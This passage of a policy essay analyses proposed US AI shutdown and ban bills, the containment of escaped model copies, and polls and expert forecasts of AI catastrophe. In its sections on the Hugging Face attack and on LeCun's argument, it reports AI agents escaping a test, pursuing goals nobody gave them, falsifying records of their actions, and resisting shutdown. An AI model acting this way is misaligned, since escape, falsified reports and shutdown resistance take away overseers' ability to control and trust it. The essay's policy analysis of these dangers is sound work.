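The export controls give this objection some support. According to ChinaTalk, BIS will review licences for rented computing case by case but has not said which factors it will consider. Lau and colleagues report that while the government was investigating one of Nvidia's major customers, President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the customer's board to reinstate its chief executive. This shows how close a regulator's political superiors can be to a company it regulates, though it does not prove that politics influenced any licence.

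Supporters can reply that the monitoring could be narrow. At the prices MIRI used, 758 H100s cost about $24 million, so a rule with that limit would not affect laptops. A location check can confirm that a chip is outside a forbidden country without revealing what its owner is doing. Legislators could also publish the criteria for licences and let applicants challenge refusals in court. A few companies already own much of the hardware, so leaving computing unmonitored does not spread power evenly.

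This is a good answer for the next few years, but it weakens as thresholds age. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, work that needs 758 H100s today would need about three in five years. A regulator who still wanted to control that ability would have to monitor equipment that a small office could afford. Scher and colleagues would try to prevent this by restricting research into better algorithms, but officials would then have to monitor researchers as well as chips.

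## Bills for shutdown powers and bans

No American AI law now in force gives an official an express power to stop a dangerous model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create such a power. Members of both parties introduced the two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make it a crime to build some AI systems.

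| Bill | Who is covered | What lets the government act | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop | An incident that has already happened | $20 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for those that spend and earn more | An imminent catastrophic risk | $10 million per violation per day, and 10 years in prison |
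| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or entity | Developing or deploying a forbidden system | Dissolution of the company, and 20 years in prison |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote the Kill Switch Act, which would create a shutdown duty for AI companies, backed by an emergency power. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to stop its model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut the whole system down.

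*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, also promises a "graduated response framework", from slowing a system down to stopping it. But the bill only tells the Secretary to consider requiring intermediate measures, such as cutting a model's computing power, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. These measures matter because a hospital or a power company may rely on the model, and officials will hesitate to act if they can only switch it off.

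The Secretary could give a company orders after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill recognises four kinds of incident:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
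- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of these categories requires harm. An agent that changed its own safety settings without permission would qualify even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's SB 53 requires a death or an injury before loss of control counts. The government could therefore act while the failure was still small. But the last category is very broad. An AI shop assistant that kept offering unauthorised refunds might fall within it, and the company would then have to report it within 15 days.

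A company that received an order would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and warn users. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

The fines are much larger than California's, at up to $2 million a day for breaking the act's general rules and $20 million a day for breaching its emergency provisions. But a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If the order covered its main product, it would lose less by paying the fine than by complying. The government could ask a court to force the company to comply, and companies openly defy judges much less often than they choose to pay fines, so the lawsuit is probably the more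 effective threat.

Another clause could excuse the failure that the bill is meant to prevent. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If the Secretary ordered a shutdown and the switch did not work, the company could argue that the switch had a defect, repair it three weeks later and pay nothing. The bill does not expressly require companies to test their switches or to make them work without the model's cooperation, though the Secretary might add both requirements by rule.

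The definition of a covered company has gaps too. The $500 million in revenue must come from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means the particular system, a model released in September 2026 would have no revenue from 2025 and would be exempt until at least January 2027. Developers often replace their models within a year, so the newest and most capable one might regularly be exempt. If "technology" means a company's whole family of models, a new release would not create this exemption. The Secretary must update the definitions every year and could specify which meaning applies.

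The cheaper cloud computing gets, the more operations it takes to reach the $100 million threshold. At $2 an hour for one of Nvidia's H100 chips, $100 million buys 50 million hours, enough for about 7 × 10^25 operations at 40% of maximum speed. At $1 an hour, it buys twice as many.

### Applying the bill to the Hugging Face attack

Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses the problems behind the attack. OpenAI is big enough to be covered, but the bill is written for systems that a company offers to outsiders, and the model mainly responsible for the attack was for internal use only. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold, so the duty might have applied to them.

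The next obstacle is the bill's exemption for "red-teaming or other structured testing", because the agents were taking a test when they broke out. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so California or the Justice Department could argue that a test that let agents reach another company's servers doesn't qualify. OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The government's best answer would be that nobody had designed the attack on Hugging Face as part of the test, so the attack was not structured testing. A court could accept either reading. The news agency Anadolu concluded that the attack would not necessarily have triggered the law.

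If the attack did count, it would meet several of the triggers. The agents pursued a goal nobody had given them, and some falsified records of their actions. But an order would have come too late, for the same reason that SB 1047's kill switch would probably have made little difference. An earlier report on the internet access that staff noticed in May could have helped more, but that access also occurred in a training and testing system, so the question of whether the exemption applied would have arisen again.

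Legislators could repair most of this by covering internal models and by ending the exemption once a system leaves its test environment.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, already covers internal use and divides developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. Developers that over three years have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Counting spending brings in a well-funded laboratory long before it reaches the $500 million in yearly sales that SB 53 requires, although a laboratory with no revenue would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent.

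The list of reportable incidents resembles California's but drops the most important limit. Loss of control counts whether or not anyone is injured, and so does any unauthorised copying of the weights. The exception for tests applies only to deception. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of having facts that supported a reasonable belief that it had lost control. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer could still dispute whether the May warning signs qualified.

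Developers in the top tier would also need an independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department licenses. While an ordinary auditor would check whether a company follows its framework, the verifier would have to judge whether the framework is good enough. It would also have to report at least every six months and refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. This resembles Scherer's agency, but with private inspectors instead of public ones.

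They would apply a cost-benefit standard, under which mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $200 billion and has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $50 trillion. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $500 billion and the model fails. The result therefore depends on whether the chance is 0.1% or 1%, and no test record could establish that for a disaster that has never happened. The comparison also lets a company offset a risk to everyone with benefits that go mostly to its customers.

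The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. The company could demand a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide and would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

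The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a material chance of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Read literally, the definition requires the chance to exist now but doesn't require the disaster to be near, so officials could act early. Developers would also have a reason to understate danger, because an honest risk assessment could become evidence for an order against them. The bill bars knowingly false statements in the reports that developers publish when they release a model, but a company that doesn't investigate a risk closely could understate it without knowingly saying anything false.

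Like the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act has a problem with its threshold. The Commerce Department may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass a new law to lower it as dangerous abilities come to require less compute.

### The dispute over preemption

In exchange for these duties, the FRONTIER Act would displace state laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) presents this as a national standard that prevents a patchwork of state rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets.

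The text is less clear about those targets. It bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers. A state could argue that a duty already in force is not new, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give the sponsors' summary. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, since they fall under none of the three subjects. A state shutdown duty like the one in SB 1047 would arguably survive too, because it requires a company to keep the ability to shut down its models and does not in itself require it to disclose, audit or report anything.

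On paper, the federal duties are stronger than most of what they would replace. Their definition of an incident is broader than California's, and their fines of up to $1 million accumulate daily. A more serious objection is that the preemption clause would take effect immediately, while developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. If the clause does cover existing state laws, there could be months when neither set of rules applies. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that delays preemption until the federal duties begin.

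The longer-term drawback is that states could not respond if federal officials raised the thresholds or neglected enforcement. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue for penalties, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would block or pause the state lawsuits.

An earlier version of the plan, a June draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp in CQ-Roll Call. The clause in the FRONTIER Act covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Opponents quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the June draft "a giveaway to the AI industry".

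The Senate has rejected preemption before, voting 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. That proposal offered no federal safety rules in return, so the vote does not show how senators would treat a bill that does.

### A ban on superintelligence

A bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). President Trump's executive order on AI review expressly disclaimed such a licensing system.

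Sanders and Casar changed their definition of artificial superintelligence within three weeks. Their summary from the start of September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's frontier models arguably meet that definition. By 23 September, the sponsors described a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to their press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

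The newer wording is narrower, but developers still can't be sure what it covers. It does not specify whether the human in the comparison is an average adult or the best expert in each field, or how to count domains. A system also qualifies if it has "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", which nobody can safely test for. Another pending bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, uses a different definition of superintelligence that includes long-term autonomous operation, according to Congress Docket.

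These uncertainties matter more here than in a disclosure law, because a researcher who guesses wrong about a model's future abilities could face up to 20 years in prison. The pause could use a compute threshold instead. A threshold of 10^25 operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would stop training runs a tenth the size of the smallest that SB 53 covers.

The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. This sensibly tries to act before superintelligence exists, but the experiments described earlier found deception in several current models. If the ban applies to any capacity to deceive, it would cover much of the existing industry. If the department may decide how much deception is too much, the statute itself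 would not set the limit.

According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the bill's "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve, lose its charter and stop doing business permanently. As a deterrent, dissolution has the same limit as bankruptcy. But an engineer or executive who would lose only some shares in a bankruptcy may be unwilling to risk 20 years in prison, and a company can't train a frontier model without many such people.

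The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built. This power would work best if the developer had reported the system and still controlled it. Destroying a system that had escaped would depend on finding its copies.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the Kill Switch Act, did not endorse the ban and asked for a more measured approach.

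Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of American policy but would start the domestic pause without waiting for one. The bill therefore faces the race argument in its strongest form, though a country that had already paused might be more credible when asking others to pause.

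### What an order can reach after the weights are copied

A shutdown order requires a company to shut down the model on its own machines, so it does not stop a copy running elsewhere.

The copying could be over long before any official heard of it. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would transfer a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, while the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours for a report and the Kill Switch Act allows 15 days. The transfer would take about nine days if the developer limited all outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to 10 megabits per second. A rule requiring such a limit would hinder escape more than any shutdown order would, unless the model found another connection, as OpenAI's agents did. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights but lets them choose the method, subject to minimum standards that the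 Commerce Department would write.

The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary give orders only to the covered company "at issue". If an escaped copy of an AI were running on rented servers, their owner would usually be a different company. The Secretary could ask the owner to shut the servers down, and it would probably agree, but the bill would not require it to.

The FRONTIER Act goes further, with an order that would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert" with them. A cloud provider that hosted the model for the developer would have to comply. The order would also apply to altered versions of the model, including compressed or retrained ones, and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

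The order would cover every altered version of the model, but it would not bind most of the third parties who might hold one. A thief does not act in concert with the developer, and neither does a cloud provider that an AI agent has tricked into renting it a server. People who downloaded an open-weight model before the order would also mostly be beyond its reach.

Lawmakers could fill part of this gap by letting officials give emergency orders to any cloud provider or data centre in the country. Officials would also need access to providers' private data to find the copies, and the findings of Bollinger and colleagues support giving them that access.

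Containment then depends on speed. Suppose the number of copies doubles every day and officials then find and stop a fixed share of them. If they stop half, the total stays the same. If they stop 60%, it falls by a fifth each day, and a thousand copies would dwindle to about one in a month, but if they stop only 40%, it grows by a fifth each day. A frontier model probably could not double every day for long, since suitable hardware is scarce, but a smaller one might.

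To reach copies on private machines, police would need search warrants and would have to know which addresses to search. For copies abroad, the government would have to ask another state for help, perhaps through the incident channel the United States and China agreed to set up. If that failed, the remaining measures would be crude, such as disconnecting whole networks or cutting power to a region. These would harm hospitals, banks and the communications that responders depend on. A government might have to decide on such measures without knowing whether it could still regain control.

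The two shutdown bills would also do little against Skynet itself, because neither gives anyone outside the chain of command a way to stop a military model. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the Kill Switch Act applies to companies that sell access to a system.

### The case against shutdown powers

An opponent could argue that the bill adds less than it would if no protections existed. Lieu's office says that no current rule requires developers to be able to intervene when a system misbehaves, but a company that runs a model on its own or rented servers can already turn it off, because customers reach it through a service the company controls. Fraud, hacking and negligence law also apply to AI companies, as California's lawsuit shows.

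This objection is right about ordinary shutdowns. It is weaker when a company does not want to stop, or when its system has grown so complicated that nobody has checked whether every part can stop at once. Lieu's office also complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. If that is accurate, the government already has a kind of shutdown power, though Congress did not design it for that purpose. That supports the opponents' point about the baseline, but it is also a good reason to replace an improvised power with one that has written limits.

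It is less clear whether those limits are strong enough, because an official who can stop a company's main product can use that power to threaten the company over something else. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which one judge found retaliation, shows that this worry is realistic. The Kill Switch Act gives the decision to a single cabinet member, and its triggers are broad enough to fit many harmless malfunctions. The cabinet member's only duties are to consult two other officials, keep the order proportionate and report to Congress.

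The FRONTIER Act has better safeguards. The Secretary must justify a final order in writing, tell Congress about any order within three days, and withdraw it once the danger has passed. But no court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, unless the company claimed that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A Secretary could therefore halt a developer for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence in court. The bill forbids repeating the order on the same facts, but 45 days is about a quarter of the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues thought the United States might have over China.

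The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, unless that law expressly referred to this section. This would prevent another improvised use of export law on that ground. It would also conflict with the Kill Switch Act, which contains no such reference. If Congress passed both bills as written, a company that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that only Commerce had the power to issue it. Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sponsors both bills and so has a reason to reconcile them.

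Supporters reject the claim that innovation would suffer. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network in the statement from Lieu's office. According to the statement, customers will trust agents more if their developers can stop them. This is a plausible argument for requiring a switch, which should be fairly cheap for a company that hosts its own model. The analogy has little bearing on the power to order the switch's use, because drivers decide for themselves when to brake.

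The harm done by that power depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose officials examine 200 incidents a year, of which one is truly dangerous. If they order a shutdown in 95% of dangerous cases and, by mistake, in 5% of harmless ones, they will order about ten needless shutdowns for each necessary one. Ten interruptions may be acceptable if they prevent a catastrophe, but businesses would stop building on a service that might be shut down for weeks. Mistakes would do much less harm if officials slowed a model or disabled one ability while they investigated. The Kill Switch Act would be better if it required companies to be able to do this.

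Regulatory capture means that an industry ends up controlling the rules meant for it. One version of the charge is that large companies welcome expensive rules because small rivals can't afford them. The thresholds in both House bills largely address this concern, since a new company with modest spending would face few duties or none. The opposite version is that companies accept weak federal rules to get rid of stronger state ones. The preemption clause makes this concern more serious, especially as the Commerce Department can narrow the act's coverage but not widen it.

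The AI industry could also capture the verifiers. The FRONTIER Act would require them to show independence from the industry, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether they were independent. But most people who know how to evaluate frontier models learned at the companies that build them or hope to work there. The verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so the threat of losing their licence would have to deter negligence in place of liability.

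### Prospects in Congress

None of the three bills has become law. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The Kill Switch Act gained ten new sponsors between 15 September and 5 October, nine of them Democrats, but PolicyRisk's record shows no roll-call vote. One of the ten, Rep. Brad Sherman, has his own bill on researching AI threats. His office says an earlier call for a six-month pause in AI development did not produce one, "nor is any future pause likely". A legislator who expects development to continue has a reason to want a way to interrupt it.

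Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act, and the House sent it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It seems to have the best chance of the three bills, because it offers the administration the federal preemption that Trump sought in his 2025 executive order. The emergency power is the part most likely to be dropped in negotiations. If Congress kept the preemption but not that power, the act would be a national version of the state laws, and there would still be no official with express power to stop a model.

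In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills because of the recent escapes, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

Sanders and Casar said their ban should be a top priority for Democrats if they won back Congress in the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Even then, Trump could veto the ban until January 2029, and he told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence". Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, so the ban would need many Republican votes. Those may be hard to win because its two lead sponsors are among the most left-wing members of Congress. More Republicans could support the ban after a serious accident, but Congress would then have to pass it quickly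 enough to affect whatever developers were already training.

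## What surveys and expert forecasts show

Congress is more likely to create a shutdown power or a ban if voters want one, and whether either makes sense depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Pollsters have asked the public about such measures, and several research groups have asked experts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Both sets of answers vary greatly with the wording of the question.

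### Polls on slowing or stopping AI

Four recent polls asked Americans to choose between more caution and less. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll of adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. The same month, Public First, polling for Politico, interviewed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* gives the American results. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a poll about that bill by Data for Progress, a left-leaning pollster, of more than 1,300 likely voters. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters.

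| Poll | Choice | More caution | Less caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | Develop AI carefully, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 80% | 20% |
| Data for Progress | Support or oppose pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast, or its speed is about right or too slow | 64% | 35% |
| Public First | Pause the development of more advanced models, or continue it | 48% | 31% |

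Support for a pause was 68% in the Data for Progress poll and 48% in the Public First poll. Data for Progress asked about a pause until rules exist and the permanent ban as a single proposal, so nobody can tell how many of the 68% wanted both. Public First gave people one reason to support a pause, that AI is already advanced enough, and one to oppose it, that more powerful models would greatly benefit humanity. Its lower figure reflects undecided people more than opponents, since 21% chose neither option, compared with 7% in the Data for Progress poll.

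CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 adults taken from 16 to 18 September. Most wanted to slow AI down and very few wanted to stop it completely, but most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. A treaty that slowed both countries might satisfy these respondents, but a pause by the United States alone, as in the Sanders and Casar bill, would satisfy only their wish to slow AI down.

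In September 2023, the polling company YouGov presented the argument about China to 1,118 Americans in five wordings for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that a majority rejected it each time, and that 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. Support for a ban therefore predates the break-ins of 2026, but the 63% and the 68% come from different questions, so they do not show a trend.

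About eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. One respondent, a Minnesota truck driver named Ron Theusch, mentioned *The Terminator*, but his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

Politico's claim that 63% of Americans think AI could destroy humanity also needs careful reading, because the figure combines everyone who called the risk certain, substantial or moderate. Across the six countries, an average of 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, while about 26% chose "moderate". Someone who chose "moderate" may have had a 2% chance in mind, or a 20% chance.

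None of these questions was about a shutdown duty. The closest question to that comes from a University of Maryland survey of 20,000 voters in 28 competitive congressional districts. In one Colorado district, 80% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans wanted new AI programs to pass a government test before release, according to Colorado Politics' *Survey* (2026). The same shares supported a new federal agency to monitor AI and enforce rules.

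Voters agree much less about who should oversee AI. When Fox News asked, 28% chose the industry itself, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) describes a later poll in which 51% wanted to coordinate regulation with other countries and 49% wanted the United States to act independently. Six in ten Republicans preferred independent action, which would make it harder to win their support for a treaty.

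### The November exit polls

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. According to Lau and colleagues, this appears to give lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy.

The mandate is hard to interpret because NBC's figure combines AI with data centres. Someone who voted against a server farm that might raise local electricity prices counts the same as someone who fears losing control of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities opposed a data centre in their own community, and that earlier polling linked doubts about data centres to concerns about the environment and resources. Voters who think AI does more harm than good also tend to oppose data centres, but a legislator could address most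 complaints about electricity and water without making any AI model safer.

"More than half" is also a smaller share than some other issues drew. In exit polls that CBS News (2026) published on election night, roughly nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When asked to pick the most important issue from a list, voters chose the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy.

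### What AI researchers estimate

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. In the main question, researchers estimate how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

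Researchers' answers varied widely around the median. Across three versions of the question, 26% of researchers gave a probability of at least 25%, while 49% gave less than 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that the answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. The study also collected answers to the same question from 241 language models, but these are hardly independent evidence, since the models learn from what people write.

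The question also combines two different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the collapse of civilisation would not necessarily mean extinction, because people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. An AI that destroyed global institutions would still need a way to kill the survivors. A researcher could therefore answer 10% while thinking extinction itself very unlikely.

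AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and got a response from about 10%. Roughly 760 people gave a probability of at least 10%, but nobody knows how the other 90% of those invited would have answered. The estimates could be biased in either direction. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics stayed away in 2024 for the same reason, the new estimates are too high. But AI Impacts thinks it reached too few researchers at frontier companies, several of whom have given high estimates in public.

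AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers the complaint about wording by noting that four versions of the question gave similar results in 2023, with medians of 5% or 10%. This shows that small changes in wording matter little, but all four versions asked about outcomes similar to extinction. Elsewhere in the survey, two descriptions with similar meanings led to answers 56 years apart. Researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but put the date at which every occupation could be automated at 2098.

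When a team at University College London asked AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI, only 3.4% of 3,718 answers named existential risk, according to Karanam in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Another 4% named alignment and control, while 10.6% named malicious use. One researcher worried about how people use much less intelligent AI, not about "a HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario". These results give a very different impression from those of AI Impacts, but the two are compatible, because a person can put the chance of disaster at 10% and still worry more about something that is already happening.

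Experts also disagree when they choose from a list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from 24 kinds of risk. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of the experts picked. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% would have picked each risk.

A high estimate also doesn't show what researchers want done. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% said faster development than now would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower and 29% said the current speed. Respondents agreed more about research, with 72% wanting more work on AI safety.

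### Forecasters and insiders

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in 2022 that compared experts with superforecasters, people who have a record of accurate predictions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. The estimates differed at least fourfold between the two groups and between the two kinds of disaster.

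A good record on short-term questions may not carry over to forecasts for 2100. Both groups also underestimated AI, giving it less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It reached that standard in July 2025. FRI asked about a catastrophe again in late spring 2026. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* relays Bloomberg's view that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

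People inside AI companies often give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading laboratories. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Palisade acknowledges that the group is unrepresentative, because it found people through its own contacts and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

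Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at between 40% and 60%.

These estimates also cover different periods. AI Impacts sets no deadline in its main question, while Hubinger's figure is for one decade. If the risk stayed at 10% a decade until 2100, the total risk would be about 54%, so two people who both say "10%" may disagree widely about the danger.

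### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, think such forecasts rest on a mistaken view of AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. A model may improve in months, but hospitals, banks and armies adopt it slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have time to notice failures and correct them.

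Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. A system can do great harm only if it has access to money, machines or weapons, and it normally gets that access by proving reliable in less important work. A system that misunderstood its orders as badly as Skynet does would fail at small jobs first, and nobody would then put it in charge of strategic defence. Narayanan and Kapoor think the probability estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because there is no record of similar events from which to calculate them.

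Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the wish to survive and dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, so a machine would have it only if someone built it in. LeCun also thinks that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that lawmakers should concentrate on resilience, making society better able to withstand failures and attacks whatever their cause. For example, hospitals would keep backups that work without a network, and software companies would fix weaknesses faster. Existing regulators would handle AI in their own fields, as aviation authorities already do with flight software. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting powerful models to a few licensed companies, because this would concentrate power and leave defenders with fewer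 tools. But they support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which are useful even if the danger turns out to be small.

The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this position. OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible, so slow adoption protected nobody, and the agents gained access no one had given them. The shutdown experiments also weaken LeCun's argument, since a model may resist being switched off just to finish its task. However, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion with ordinary security work, which is what resilience is supposed to achieve.

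Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can support a rule that keeps AI away from nuclear launch controls as readily as someone who fears superintelligence, because it is an ordinary safety rule for a dangerous industry. Their disagreement therefore matters less than it seems for preventing the events of the films.

### The case for alarm

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable. He mentioned engineered viruses, cyberattacks and an AI that causes chaos just by talking to people. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) also quotes him saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it". So he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that the number is unreliable, but he concludes that people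 should be cautious because they have never dealt with anything more intelligent than themselves.

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March that deploying models that could evade human control is "not acceptable". In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, compares AI companies' plan to build superintelligence to Russian roulette, which carries a 17% chance of death with one bullet in six chambers.

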